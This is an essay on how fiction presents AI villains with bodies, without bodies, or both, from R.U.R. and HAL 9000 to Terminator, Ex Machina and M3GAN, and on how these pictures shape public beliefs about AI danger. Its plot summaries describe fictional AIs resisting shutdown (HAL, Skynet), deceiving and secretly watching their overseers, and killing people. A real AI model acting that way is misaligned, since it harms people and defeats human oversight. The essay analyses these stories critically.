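# Embodied and disembodied AI villains in fiction and public beliefs about AI danger

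## What counts as an embodied or a disembodied machine villain

Hostile machines appeared in fiction before computers existed. Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) describes a country whose people ban machinery for fear of what it might evolve into, and plays, stories, films and games have since featured many machines that kill, imprison or rule over people. Some of these machines have a body, like the Terminator, a robot assassin that passes for a man, or Ava, the android in the film *Ex Machina* (2014). Others are a voice, a computer or a network, like HAL 9000, the computer that runs the spaceship in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), or the Entity, the rogue program in the recent *Mission: Impossible* films.

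Journalists, campaigners, politicians and ordinary people borrow these figures when they talk about real artificial intelligence. Which figure they borrow could matter, because someone who pictures a robot with a gun will look for danger in a different place from someone who pictures a computer that refuses to open a door.

### Two early models and a name for the fear

The early model for villains with bodies is Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), in which a factory makes artificial workers who revolt and slaughter most of humanity. The play brought the word "robot", from a Slavonic word for forced labour, into science fiction. The early model for villains without bodies is E. M. Forster's older story "The Machine Stops" (1909), in which people depend on a worldwide mechanical system for everything they need, and the system breaks down. They have nobody to fight, whereas the humans in *R.U.R.*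 can see who is coming to kill them.

Isaac Asimov, who began publishing robot stories in 1940, coined the term "Frankenstein complex" for the fear of mechanical men. The name comes from Mary Shelley's 1818 novel, in which a scientist makes a living creature, abandons it and dies after a long feud with it. Asimov thought the fear was misplaced. The robots in his fiction obey a built-in law against harming humans, but the public still distrusts them, especially the ones that look most human. He also wrote about Multivac, a giant computer that in some stories gains power over the whole world, and the people in those stories mostly don't mind. The Frankenstein complex is therefore a fear of robots, especially lifelike ones, and using the term for any fear of AI leaves out the role of human resemblance.

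### Three questions

An antagonist, or villain, is the character or system whose actions threaten the people in the story, whether or not it means harm. Forster's Machine therefore counts, although it has no intentions. A machine that is only a weapon does not count. For example, the nano-robots in *Agent Cody Banks* (2003) eat whatever their owners program them to eat, so the owners are the villains. A University of Edinburgh table of AI films, which lists each machine's physical form, temperament and role, gives the nano-robots' role as a resource of the villains.

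Three questions sort the machines that do qualify:

1. Do the characters and the audience identify the villain with one body?
2. Does it act in only one place at a time?
3. Does destroying that body end it?

A villain is embodied if the answer to all three questions is yes. Ava clearly qualifies, and so do Čapek's robots, because each robot in the crowd counts as an individual. A disembodied antagonist runs on hardware but has no single acting body that anyone could identify as the villain. A hybrid antagonist is a disembodied system that sends out bodies to act for it, as Skynet, the military computer in the *Terminator* films, sends out Terminators. Where the answers conflict, the one about destruction should count most, because it determines whether the people in the story can win by fighting or must find another way to stop the villain.

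A disembodied villain still depends on physical hardware. HAL occupies a room full of computer modules, and AM, the supercomputer in Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967), fills an underground labyrinth. *6G Communication Networks Enabling Embodied Agents* (2026) defines disembodied agents as ones that work in virtual spaces without relying on physical entities. Taken literally, that definition excludes every program, because all software runs on hardware. But the paper adds that such agents can still affect the physical world indirectly, through intermediaries. Disembodied villains kill this way, by controlling a door, a missile or an air supply.

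### Rival definitions

Researchers do not agree on what "embodied" means, and some of their definitions would move famous villains from one class to another. *Making High-Level AI Design Decisions Explicit Using a Binary Stream System-Designation Approach* (2024) counts an AI system as embodied if it has continuous access to information about its own hardware and software, such as battery charge or processor use. The system does not need to be able to move anything, and the paper compares one that cannot to a paralysed human. HAL monitors the ship it runs on, so by this standard it is as embodied as the Terminator. The definition is reasonable for identifying systems with a stake in their own upkeep, but it is not much use for sorting villains because it ignores a difference between HAL and the Terminator that is obvious to viewers.

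Cognitive science recognises several kinds of embodiment, including having a physical body that can exert and undergo force. *How Does Embodiment Affect the Human Perception of Computational Creativity?* (2022) observes that people often treat "embodied" as another word for "robotic". *Embodiment and Computational Creativity* (2021) adds virtual embodiment, which covers a game character with a human or animal appearance in a simulated world. The 6G paper excludes such characters and reserves "embodied" for agents with physical carriers, such as industrial arms and unmanned vehicles.

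Sci-fi Interfaces, a blog about the technology in screen science fiction, has published two schemes for classifying fictional AI. *What AI Stories Aren’t We Telling (That We Should Be)?* (2018) classes AI in a mobile form as a robot and the rest as "unembodied". This works for C-3PO, but read strictly it also makes HAL a robot, because HAL's ship moves. *Gendered AI* (2019) sorts 327 AI characters from film and television into nine kinds of embodiment, which range from faces on a screen, through AIs in buildings and vehicles, to robots that pass for human. These categories record what each machine looks like better than three broad classes do, but none of them covers one system with many bodies, a form that several of the best-known villains take.

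### Hard cases

HAL is a disputed case. Sci-fi Interfaces says in its post on gender that HAL has no body, then in the next post of the series classes HAL as "architectural", its word for an AI stuck to the walls of a building. Both judgments are defensible, but the ship is better understood as a place that HAL runs. The case for calling it HAL's body is that HAL watches the crew through lenses all over the ship, works the doors and controls the life support of the hibernating astronauts. However, a body does not normally stay in working order after its owner dies, as the ship does. At the end of the film, the surviving astronaut, David Bowman, pulls modules out of HAL's core one at a time until the mind is gone, and the ship is still there around him. In the sequel, *2010* (1984), another crew boards the same ship and switches HAL back on.

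HAL counts as a disembodied villain, even though it kills the astronaut Frank Poole with a small maintenance pod. A strict reader could call HAL a hybrid during that scene, but no character thinks the pod is the enemy, and smashing it would have left HAL just as dangerous.

Skynet never appears on screen in *The Terminator* (1984). A soldier from the future describes it, and the audience sees the robot it has sent, a T-800. On its own, the T-800 meets every criterion for an embodied villain, and the heroine destroys it in a hydraulic press. Destroying the robot actually helps Skynet, because in the second film the company that will build Skynet is working from the robot's chip. In *Terminator 3* (2003), the heroes set out to destroy Skynet's core and discover that it has none, because the software now runs on thousands of machines.

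In *Terminator: Dark Fate* (2019), Skynet no longer exists, but a Terminator it had already sent carries out its last orders and kills John Connor. This Terminator is an embodied antagonist with no system directing it. A villain therefore has to be classified separately in each work, not by name alone.

Agent Smith, in *The Matrix* (1999), is a program that polices a simulated world. He has a human body there, so whether he counts as embodied depends on whether embodiment requires a physical body. A useful test is what happens when someone kills him. Smith works by taking over the simulated body of a person wired into the Matrix. If someone shoots him, that person dies and Smith takes over someone else. This makes him a hybrid even in the first film, where he acts in only one place at a time, although he borrows his bodies while Skynet manufactures them. He is clearly a hybrid in the sequels,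 where he copies himself onto almost everyone in the Matrix and onto one man in the real world.

Ultron first appeared in Marvel's comics in 1968 as a robot. In *Avengers: Age of Ultron* (2015), it starts as a defence program, gives itself a crude body and then a better one, and builds an army of drones. The film encourages viewers to see the best body, which has most of the lines, as the real Ultron. But after one of the heroes destroys that body, a drone still sets off the doomsday machine, and the threat ends only when the last drone is gone, so Ultron is a hybrid too. Sci-fi Interfaces codes most attributes of characters who change during a story as they are at the end. Ultron would then be coded as a single drone, which is hardly how people remember the character.

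A disembodied villain with human helpers still counts as disembodied, not as a hybrid. The Entity has a killer named Gabriel working for it, but he is a man with his own life and motives, not the program's body.

The table applies the questions to eleven works.

| Work | Date | Medium | Class | Threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The Machine Stops" | 1909 | Short story | Disembodied | A worldwide system that keeps everyone alive breaks down |
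| *R.U.R.* | 1920 | Play | Embodied | Artificial workers revolt and kill most of humanity |
| "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" | 1967 | Short story | Disembodied | A military supercomputer tortures the last five people alive |
| *2001: A Space Odyssey* | 1968 | Film | Disembodied | A ship's computer kills all but one of the crew |
| *Westworld* | 1973 | Film | Embodied | The robots in a theme park start killing the guests |
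| *The Terminator* | 1984 | Film | Hybrid | A defence computer wages war on humanity and sends a robot into the past to kill its enemy's mother |
| *The Matrix* | 1999 | Film | Hybrid | Machines keep people in a simulation and hunt those who escape |
| *Ex Machina* | 2014 | Film | Embodied | An android turns on its maker and on the man who might have rescued it |
| *Avengers: Age of Ultron* | 2015 | Film | Hybrid | A peacekeeping program decides to save the Earth by wiping out humanity |
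| *M3GAN* | 2022 | Film | Embodied | A high-tech doll becomes a murderer |
| *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* | 2023 | Film | Disembodied | A rogue program corrupts the digital information that governments rely on |

Both embodied and disembodied machine villains still appear in fiction. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why AI stories are more about humans than about machines* mentions the supercomputers in *Mission: Impossible* and the Netflix thriller *Heart of Stone* (2023) alongside the doll in *M3GAN*, all villains from the same couple of years.

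### From the villain to the viewer

Anthropomorphism means ascribing human form, feelings or motives to something that is not human. The habit is much older than machines. Schelde (1993), in *Androids, Humanoids, and Other Science Fiction Monsters*, argues that science fiction films are a modern folklore. People once gave the dangers of forests and rivers a human-like shape as trolls and ogres, and films now offer monsters from the laboratory. A body makes a villain easy to anthropomorphize, but it isn't necessary. AM has no face but is consumed with rage, and viewers have spent decades discussing the state of mind of HAL, which has a glass lens and a pleasant voice.

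Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users intended. It requires neither hatred nor a faulty part. In Arthur C. Clarke's novel *2001*, HAL has a standing duty to report information accurately and special orders to hide the mission's purpose from the two astronauts who are awake. Killing the crew would satisfy both instructions because nobody would be left to lie to, but no one at mission control wanted that solution. Misalignment depends on a villain's goals rather than its body, so a villain of any class can be misaligned or simply malicious.

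A public model of AI risk is the set of beliefs that non-specialists hold about five things: what the machine is, what its goals are, how it acts and against whom, when the danger comes, and how people stop it. Few people have thought through all five, and a film can supply the missing beliefs without anyone noticing.

Suppose a viewer's whole picture of AI danger came from *Terminator 2* (1991). The machine would be a defence computer with robot soldiers. It wants to survive, sees humans as the threat, and starts a nuclear war against everybody. The danger begins at 2:14 a.m. on 29 August 1997, when the computer becomes self-aware and its operators panic and try to switch it off. The way to stop it is to destroy the research before anyone completes it.

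A viewer who knew only *2001* would fill in the same five parts quite differently. The machine is a trusted colleague that runs the ship. Its goal is to complete the mission. It harms a handful of people through the equipment that keeps them alive. The danger develops during routine operation, beginning with an apparently mistaken report of a faulty component. Someone can still stop the machine by hand if he can get back inside the ship.

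## How a body shapes a machine villain

A machine with a single body can hide in a crowd, chase someone down a street, make someone fall in love with it and burn to death. A program in a computer room can't do any of this without help. Each of the following three plots depends on the villain having a body. In Fritz Lang's silent film *Metropolis* (1927), the inventor Rotwang gives his robot the face of Maria, a young woman whom the city's workers trust. In *The Terminator*, the T-800 arrives in Los Angeles from 2029 to kill Sarah Connor, a waitress whose future son will lead the human resistance. In *Ex Machina*, Ava lives behind locked doors in the remote house of Nathan, the technology boss who built her, and a young programmer called Caleb comes to test her.

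### Danger in one place

The T-800 has to find Sarah Connor before it can kill her. The war destroyed most records, so Skynet knows her name and her city but not her address. The T-800 looks up "Sarah Connor" in the phone book and starts killing the women with that name one after another. Filmsite's *The Terminator (1984)* quotes Kyle Reese, the soldier who has come back to protect her, as saying that the machine was "just being systematic". Because the T-800 has only one body, it has to travel between addresses, which gives Sarah time to hear about the murders on television and get frightened before it reaches her.

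James Cameron, the film's director, made the machine even more ignorant in his first prose outline, *Terminator* (1982). There it doesn't know how to drive, a skill that a disembodied villain running the city's traffic lights would not need. It watches an elderly woman put her car in the wrong gear, bump over a concrete barrier and back out again. Then it steals a car and copies her exactly, including the mistake.

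In *Ex Machina*, Ava can hurt only the people in the house with her, and for most of the film only if someone opens a door. She talks to Caleb through a glass wall. Nathan thinks he is safe as long as the locks work. Ava needs an accomplice to get past them, and Caleb reprograms the security system to open the doors during a power cut.

In *Metropolis*, the robot can deceive the workers because a body can be in only one place. Joh Fredersen, the master of the city, tells Rotwang to hide the real Maria in his house before the robot takes her place. The deception would fail if the workers saw two Marias at once.

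### Passing as human

Fredersen wants the robot to ruin the workers' trust in Maria, who has been telling them to wait peacefully for someone to reconcile them with their masters. Rotwang first tests the disguise by having the robot perform a striptease for the city's rich men, none of whom realises she is a machine. She then goes underground and preaches revolt to workers who think she is Maria. Fredersen's son Freder, who loves the real Maria, tries to expose the impostor and fails.

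The T-800 needs its flesh for two reasons. The time machine can send only living tissue or something wrapped in it. Skynet also built such cyborgs to get into the camps where the surviving humans were hiding, according to EBSCO's *The Terminator (film)*. In the British Film Institute's interview *The Terminator came to me in a dream*, Cameron says he first pictured Lance Henriksen as a physically nondescript infiltrator, but changed his mind when he met Arnold Schwarzenegger and thought of "a human Panzer tank". Schwarzenegger's build makes him less convincing as an infiltrator but much more frightening once the disguise no longer matters.

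Nathan deliberately leaves much of Ava's body visibly mechanical. In Alan Turing's original test, a judge exchanges written messages with a hidden machine and a hidden person and tries to tell which is which. Nathan instead lets Caleb see that Ava is a machine and asks whether he still feels that she has a mind. Caleb becomes so unsure of the difference between humans and machines that he cuts his arm to check that he bleeds. Ava hides her mechanical body only at the end, when she covers it with skin from older robots, puts on a dress and leaves on the helicopter that came for Caleb.

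An article in The Conversation (2024) about a study of more than 50 AI films describes a recurring fear that machines may be hiding among us, unrecognised. This fear requires the machine to have a body, so it doesn't apply to a disembodied villain like HAL.

### Pursuit and combat

*The Terminator* began with a fever dream James Cameron had in Rome in 1981, in which a chrome skeleton came out of a fire. His first sketch showed the skeleton cut in half at the waist, dragging itself across a floor with a kitchen knife. He told the BFI that the T-800 owes as much to the killers of late-1970s slasher films, such as Michael Myers in *Halloween*, as to science fiction. Those killers keep coming after injuries that should have stopped them. The T-800 likewise gets up after shotgun blasts, a car crash and an exploding fuel tanker. It loses more of its human covering as it goes, so the audience can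 follow the fight by looking at its body. Reese finally blows the bare skeleton in half, and the upper part still crawls after Sarah.

In *The Terminator*, Kyle Reese warns Sarah Connor that nobody can bargain or reason with the machine. She can only run or fight, which are the things action films show best.

Cameron's first outline had a second robot that pulled itself back together after an explosion. A similar robot appears in *Terminator 2* as the T-1000, whose liquid metal closes over bullet holes. It is much harder to hurt than the T-800, but it still has to catch people, and it is destroyed in a vat of molten steel.

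Ava, in *Ex Machina*, is a poor fighter. Nathan breaks her arm with a metal bar, and she kills him only after Kyoko, his silent robot servant, stabs him in the back. A machine with the T-800's strength would have had less reason to charm Caleb. In *Metropolis*, the human workers hunt the woman who led them to revolt because they believe the revolt has drowned their children.

### Desire and sympathy

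During the false Maria's dance, Lang cuts to a montage of men's eyes staring into the camera. Andreas Huyssen's *The Vamp and the Machine* (1981–82) describes the scene as a second creation of the robot, in which the desire of the watching men turns the metal machine Rotwang built into a woman. The rich men fight duels over her, and her speeches and gestures later turn the workers into a mob. Desire gives her power over people who could easily overpower her, as the workers eventually do.

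Ava relies on Caleb's sympathy at least as much as his desire. She asks him what will happen to her if she fails his test, and he learns that Nathan plans to wipe her memory and reuse her body. He also finds recordings of earlier robots, including one who beats on a door until her arms break apart. By then a viewer is likely to want Ava to escape too, and so to share what may be Caleb's mistake.

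In the first *Terminator* film, Schwarzenegger plays the T-800 with an almost blank face, and it treats people only as obstacles or targets. In *Terminator 2*, another T-800 with the same face protects Sarah Connor's son and finally sacrifices itself for him. Having an actor in the role made that reversal easy, because the audience already knew the face and only had to see the machine behave differently.

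### Destroying the body

A machine villain with a body can be destroyed, which lets a film end even if the larger problem remains. In *Metropolis*, the workers burn the false Maria at the stake, and her skin burns away, revealing the robot they have been following. Soon afterwards, Freder gets his father, Fredersen, to shake hands with the workers' foreman. The film can end there because the villain is gone, although Fredersen still owns the machines. *The Terminator* ends soon after Sarah Connor crushes the machine in a hydraulic press, although the war is still coming.

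*Ex Machina*, written and directed by Alex Garland, ends without the robot Ava being destroyed. She locks Caleb in the house and disappears into a city. She looks like everyone else there, so anyone who wanted to destroy her would first have to find her.

*M3GAN* (2022) ends by destroying its villain's body, as older films did, but hints that she survives. Gemma, a robotics designer, builds a doll to comfort her orphaned niece Cady, and the doll starts killing to protect the girl. In the final fight, M3GAN's severed upper half keeps attacking, much as the T-800's did, until Cady drives a screwdriver into her processor. A smart-home device in the house then switches itself on.

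In *M3GAN 2.0* (2025), M3GAN's mind turns out to have survived the destruction of her body, so by that test she no longer counts as an embodied villain. A military robot called Amelia also replaces her as the villain. Daniel explains in *From HAL 9000 to M3GAN* (2025) that a defence contractor misused the stolen technology to make Amelia, and that Gemma has to bring M3GAN back, stronger and deadlier, to fight it.

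Daniel compares M3GAN's turn to the one in *Terminator 2*, but the protector in that film is a new machine of the same model, whereas M3GAN is the same individual who killed people in her first film. She can make amends only because she outlived her body. She is also funny in a way the T-800 of 1984 rarely is. In her first film she breaks into a dance that looks like a teenager's TikTok video, then grabs the blade of a paper cutter and goes back to stalking her victim. Daniel argues that this campness lets viewers enjoy the fear and laugh it off. It also made her lovable enough to return as the heroine.

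### Why fiction prefers humanoid machines

A dangerous machine could have any shape, or none. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018), written with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, offers three reasons why storytellers so often choose a human one:

1. People in the West commonly believe that humans are the most intelligent animals, so they imagine other intelligent beings in human form, as they did with gods, angels and demons.
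2. Fictional machines often do human work and look like the people they replace. The god Hephaestus has golden maids in Homer's *Iliad*, and C-3PO does the job of a translator and diplomat.
3. Film and television need bodies to show, and the simplest way to put a machine into a human drama is to let an actor play it.

The report summarises discussions at four workshops with more than 150 experts, so its explanations are informed suggestions rather than measurements. The first explanation is too broad, because it also applies to HAL, who thinks and talks like a person but has no humanlike body. The second explanation fits Rotwang, who introduces his robot as the worker of the future, one that never tires or makes a mistake. But a machine can replace a worker without resembling one, as industrial robot arms have done for decades.

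The need for actors is the most convincing of the three explanations, at least for the screen. It would explain why Forster and Ellison, writing prose, could do without a humanoid villain, though two stories are not enough to prove it. Using an actor can also keep costs down. Cameron made *The Terminator* for $6.4 million, and for much of the film the robot is played by an actor in ordinary clothes.

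A humanoid body doesn't by itself make a fictional machine hostile. Japanese fiction mostly gives AI a body too, but the machine is more often a friend or a tool than in Western stories. The Royal Society's announcement of the report, *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018), contrasts the Terminator with Doraemon, a pudgy robot cat.

### The uncanny valley

The best-known theory of why humanlike machines disturb people comes from Masahiro Mori, a Japanese robotics professor who published it in 1970. In the authorised English version of his essay, *The Uncanny Valley* (2012), Mori plots people's affinity for a thing against how human it looks. An industrial robot scores close to zero on both. A toy robot with a face, arms and legs looks more human, and children love it. But affinity drops below zero just short of full human likeness, in what Mori calls the uncanny valley, and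 rises again only as the likeness approaches that of a healthy living person.

Mori's main example is a prosthetic hand that looks real but becomes eerie when someone shakes it and feels how limp and cold it is. Movement makes the peaks and the valley more extreme, so the same hand is eerier when its fingers move. He also describes a robot at the 1970 Osaka World Exposition with 29 pairs of artificial muscles in its face. Its smile was meant to look happy but became creepy when slowed to half speed.

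Masahiro Mori's idea of the uncanny valley fits M3GAN well, because she looks and moves almost like a girl. It also fits the T-800 in the later scenes of *The Terminator*, when it has lost an eye and its flesh has begun to rot, because Mori places corpses deep in the valley and moving corpses even deeper.

The uncanny valley explains the earlier scenes poorly. The T-800 looks entirely human at first because Schwarzenegger is human, and viewers fear it because they have watched it kill. MacDorman (2025), in *Chikamatsu, Mori, and the uncanny valley*, reports Mori's view that androids cannot become indistinguishable from real people, but a film director avoids this problem by casting a human. Ava would fail as a villain if she were eerie, since Caleb has to like her. In *Metropolis*, Fredersen recoils when Rotwang's robot holds out its hand, before it has Maria's face. It is still plainly a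 metal figure then, which should put it nearer the toy robot than the prosthetic hand on Mori's graph.

Mori limited the idea in a note, where he wrote that he thought eeriness was probably an instinct that protects people from close-range dangers, such as corpses and other species, rather than from windstorms and floods. If he is right, eeriness is a reaction to things nearby. It may make someone back away from M3GAN, but it can't help them judge whether a program with no face is safe.

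Daniel prefers an account by the horror theorist Noël Carroll, who argues that monsters frighten people because they don't fit normal categories. M3GAN is part girl and part machine, and she kills people as a way of caring for the child in her charge. Carroll's idea usefully covers what a villain does as well as how it looks. However, Ava also falls between human and machine, and Caleb finds that attractive.

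### Gendered bodies

Fiction usually makes a machine in human form male or female, often in an exaggerated way. The Royal Society report cites the hugely muscular, aggressive T-800 and the conventionally beautiful Ava as examples of "hyper-sexualised" AI. Critics have written most about the female machines.

Huyssen traces the female robot to the nineteenth century. Eighteenth-century craftsmen had built mechanical men and women in roughly equal numbers, but once machines began to look threatening, writers came to prefer machine-women, such as Olimpia, the automaton who bewitches a young man in E. T. A. Hoffmann's "The Sandman". Huyssen argues that men recast their fear of machines as their existing fear of female sexuality, because both women and machines seemed to threaten male control. Burning the false Maria in *Metropolis* then removes both threats, and the city can keep its technology.

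Huyssen's argument explains an otherwise baffling part of the plot of *Metropolis*. Maria tells the workers to be patient, which should please Fredersen, but Huyssen thinks he is afraid of the emotion and tenderness she stands for. The argument is stronger as a reading of the film than as a general history of female robots, for which it relies on a few literary examples and a good deal of Freudian theory.

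*Technology and the Construction of Gender in Fritz Lang's Metropolis* (2000) uses the same scenes to defend the robot. The rich men see the false Maria as a sex object, but for the workers she is a leader against real exploitation, and the workers' wives first appear in the film when they join her revolt. The article credits her with defying her programming, whereas Huyssen thinks she follows Fredersen's programming and also releases forces he can't control. If she only follows orders, she is Fredersen's weapon and he is the villain. But he nearly loses his city, which suggests that she is more than that. It is harder to call her a liberator, because the revolt also floods the workers' homes and almost kills their children, as the article admits.

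In *Unfair to Androids?*, the film historian Ian Christie (2017) finds the dangerous seductress throughout fiction from Hoffmann to Garland, and connects her with men's fear of being infatuated, deceived and humiliated. He notes exceptions such as the helpful android that Winona Ryder plays in *Alien: Resurrection* (1997). M3GAN is another kind of exception, because she is a villain in the first film but looks like a child and does harm as an overprotective babysitter.

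*Ex Machina* is the disputed case. One side sees Ava as a femme fatale, a stock character who seduces and ruins men. The Take's *Is "Ex Machina" Sexist?* sets out the charge that Ava starts as a doe-eyed virgin, becomes a schemer who can escape only by flirting, and shares the film with Kyoko, a silent Asian woman who exists for Nathan's pleasure. The Royal Society report objects that a man with no expertise decides whether Ava has humanlike intelligence, and that he was chosen because he would be attracted to her.

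Other critics see Ava as a prisoner. Katie Jones, in *Bluebeardean Futures in Alex Garland's Ex Machina (2015)*, compares the story to "Bluebeard", the fairy tale about a rich man who keeps the bodies of his murdered wives in a locked room. Nathan keeps the switched-off bodies of his earlier robots in cupboards. He also admits that he was really testing whether Ava could use Caleb to escape, and that he expected her to use her sexuality as one of the means. She flirts because he left her few other ways to get out. Vague Visages (2017) calls the femme fatale reading a pitfall for feminist viewers, and Garland has described Ava as resourceful.

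The prisoner reading explains Ava's motives better. It also answers part of the Royal Society's objection, because Nathan is the one who chooses Caleb for his desires, and Garland presents Nathan as a monster. But while Garland condemns Nathan's collection of naked women, he also puts it on screen for the audience to look at. Jones thinks the film criticises male control of technology but still finds familiar stereotypes in it and a dread of female sexuality in Ava's escape.

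Ava's decision to leave Caleb locked in, probably to die, is the hardest for her defenders to justify. Killing Nathan was arguably her only way out, but Caleb had tried to help her. Ava never explains why she leaves him, but her defenders can reply that he knows what she is, that he had watched her on camera as Nathan did, and that he expected her to run away with him.

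## How fiction makes a villain out of a machine without a body

A dangerous program has no face, but a film director still needs something to show on screen whenever it is talking, making plans or getting its way.

### Substitutes for a face

Fiction most often substitutes a voice for the body. In *The Inner Voice of the Artificial Self*, Pause (2025) argues that a human voice takes the place of the body in films about bodiless computers, because people who hear a voice imagine someone it could belong to. A voice also gives an actor a part to play, which removes one of the main reasons for making the machine a robot.

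A machine without a body leaves the camera nothing to film, so films usually add a lens or a light. HAL has a red lens, and the Entity appears on screens as a pulsing blue pattern that looks something like an eye. The lens or light gives the actors something to face while they argue with the machine.

Directors can also make the setting dangerous. In *Demon Seed* (1977), a computer called Proteus takes over its inventor's comfortable, automated house and traps his wife there. It confines her using the locks and shutters, whereas a robot would have to use its hands.

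Some machines communicate through text on a screen. Colossus, the defence computer that takes over the world in *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), issues written orders for most of the film and learns to speak only near the end. Text is colder than speech because nobody can hear doubt in it or interrupt it, but an audience will read only a limited amount of it.

Human agents let a film include the chases and fights that a bodiless villain can't take part in. In *Eagle Eye* (2008), a military computer telephones two strangers, tells them where to go and uses traffic signals and cranes to make sure they obey. However, the audience may start to see the agent as the real villain. Most films combine several of these devices, but scholars have studied the voice far more than any other.

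### The acousmêtre

In *The Voice in Cinema*, Michel Chion (1999) uses the term acousmêtre for a film character whom the audience has heard but not yet seen. The word combines "acousmatic", an old term for a sound whose source the listener can't see, with *être*, French for "being". Pythagoras is said to have taught from behind a curtain so that his appearance wouldn't distract his followers from his words.

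To count as an acousmêtre, an unseen speaker has to be part of the action and liable to appear at any moment. This rules out a narrator who comments from outside the story and has no stake in it, and a speaker on the radio, who could never come into view. Chion thinks only cinema can properly create one, because a film audience knows that someone may be standing just outside the frame.

Chion credits the acousmêtre with four powers:

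- It can be everywhere, because a voice with no visible source could be coming from any place in the story.
- It can see everything, because whoever is out of sight is in the best position to watch.
- It knows everything, because people readily assume that whoever sees all also knows all.
- It can do anything, or at least the audience can't tell what it is unable to do.

Chion calls this magical thinking and traces it to infancy, when a baby hears its mother's voice all around it, often without seeing her. The link to infancy is speculation in the Freudian style of its time, and the theory doesn't really depend on it. If viewers can't see where a character is, they can't rule anything out, which is enough to make the character seem powerful. Chion says that an all-knowing voice is less disturbing than one whose knowledge has limits nobody can locate.

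An acousmêtre loses its powers when the film shows who is speaking. In *The Wizard of Oz* (1939), Oz booms at Dorothy until her dog pulls back a curtain to reveal a little man at a microphone. His voice weakens as soon as she sees him. For Chion, the loss is complete only when the audience sees the speaker's mouth and can check that the words come from it.

A computer has no mouth, which makes this difficult. Chion's favourite example is a human villain, the criminal mastermind in Fritz Lang's early sound film *The Testament of Dr. Mabuse*, who gives orders from behind a curtain. One of his men, Kent, tears the curtain down and finds a loudspeaker, a microphone and a cut-out silhouette. There is no camera, although the voice had been reacting to everything its visitors did. The voice goes on threatening Kent as if nothing had happened, and he still has no idea where his boss is.

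Faber (2013), in *From Star Trek to Siri*, applies Chion's idea to the talking computers of film and television. She argues that such a computer is both disembodied and embodied, because it has no human body but the audience attributes its voice to an object, such as a spaceship. Viewers can never confirm that the voice comes from the object, because there is no mouth to watch. An episode of the television series *Firefly* exploits this. River Tam, a crew member who is hiding elsewhere, announces over the loudspeakers that she has merged with the ship. The camera shows only the speakers and the people listening, and Faber says that viewers believe River even though they know it is impossible.

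### How HAL sees, speaks and kills

Stanley Kubrick, the director of *2001*, took a long time to find HAL's voice. In early drafts of the script, the computer was called Athena and had a woman's voice, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *2001*. Quartz's *Why the sinister voice of HAL in “2001”* reports that the actor Martin Balsam then recorded the part. Kubrick later replaced him with Douglas Rain, a Canadian who had narrated *Universe* (1960), one of Kubrick's favourite documentaries.

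Criterion's *Remembering Two of Kubrick’s Key Collaborators* points out that most machines on screen before *2001* spoke in a choppy monotone. HAL talks like a considerate colleague and sounds unusually close. Pause notes that the astronauts' voices have some echo and HAL's has none. Listeners use echo to judge what kind of room a speaker is in, so a voice without it doesn't seem to be in any room. Chion calls a voice recorded this way an "I-voice" because it can seem to come from inside the listener's own head.

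HAL's lenses are small, and Chion admires Kubrick for not cutting to one every time the computer speaks or notices something. Faber quotes the computer scientist Michael Mateas, who observes that a reaction shot normally shows a character's feelings through the face or body. When Kubrick does cut to a lens, it looks the same whether HAL is losing an argument or planning a murder, so viewers have to guess which.

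The crew start to distrust HAL when it reports a fault in a part that turns out to work. David Bowman and Frank Poole shut themselves in a maintenance pod, switch off its communications and check that HAL no longer responds to their orders. They then agree they may have to disconnect HAL. Kubrick cuts to HAL's view through the pod window. The sound is gone, and the picture moves back and forth between the two men's lips as HAL reads them.

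The lip-reading scene in *2001: A Space Odyssey* is the best in the film for understanding HAL as a villain. The astronauts sensibly made sure HAL couldn't hear them, but neither they nor the audience knew it could read lips. After this scene, it's hard to be sure what else HAL can do.

HAL says nothing while it carries out the first four killings. Poole goes outside to put the supposedly faulty part back, and his pod turns and comes at him with its arms open. Kubrick cuts rapidly closer to HAL's lens and then to Poole tumbling through space, struggling with his air hose. Bowman asks what happened, and HAL calmly replies that it doesn't have enough information.

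While Bowman is out in another pod trying to recover Poole, HAL turns off the life support of the three hibernating crew members. They die without waking or moving. The audience watches the lines on their monitors go flat while printed warnings flash, ending with "Life functions terminated." An embodied villain would have had to go into the room and do something to them.

HAL speaks again when Bowman asks to come back in. It refuses to open the doors, explains that it knows about the plan to disconnect it, and ends the conversation. Rain, HAL's voice actor, never raises his voice. Bowman left his helmet behind, so he has to blow himself through an airlock without one.

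### Where HAL dies

Bowman goes to the chamber that holds HAL's memory and begins unscrewing the modules. HAL first asks what he is doing, then promises to do better, and finally says it is afraid and can feel its mind going. Chion thinks this is the most moving death of an acousmêtre in cinema. He points to the moment when HAL stops pleading and suddenly introduces itself, in a brighter tone, as it would have when it was new. From then on, Chion says, it is only a recording. HAL sings "Daisy Bell" more and more slowly until the voice gives out. According to Faber, this was the first song ever sung by a speech-synthesis program.

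Bowman shuts HAL down from inside a chamber that Chion describes as the computer's heart and brain. On one view, the scene finally gives HAL a location. But Chion calls HAL's end a "death in no-place", which leaves no body behind, because the voice doesn't come from the modules or anything else in the room. Bowman never sees a speaker of the kind that Dorothy and even Kent discovered.

Both views are partly right. The plot needs a place where HAL is vulnerable, and the chamber is that place. However, HAL doesn't lose its powers the way Chion says an acousmêtre normally does. The wizard's voice loses its power because Dorothy sees him, but Bowman sees nothing new that would explain HAL's voice, so he has to take the mind apart. HAL also dies slowly and describes the experience, so the audience hears the murderer of four people become a frightened victim. Faber finds that the scene lacks the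 pleasure that usually comes with killing a monster.

### Male and female voices

A voice leads the audience to imagine a man or a woman, even when the speaker is a spaceship. Faber compares HAL with the starship *Enterprise*'s computer, voiced by Majel Barrett in the original *Star Trek* series (1966–69). Barrett's computer speaks each word separately, like a cross between a robot and a telephone operator, and answers questions when someone presses a button. HAL starts conversations, beats Poole at chess and has plans of its own. Drawing on Faber's work, Pause concludes that film and television for a long time portrayed computers with female voices as knowledgeable but gave a self only to those with male voices.

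In the *Star Trek* episode "Tomorrow Is Yesterday" (1967), technicians on a planet run by women have given the ship's female computer a little more personality, and it calls Captain Kirk "dear" in a sultry voice. Kirk wants it repaired. Faber sees the joke as a sign of anxiety, because the ship is supposed to look after the men without being a woman who might desire them.

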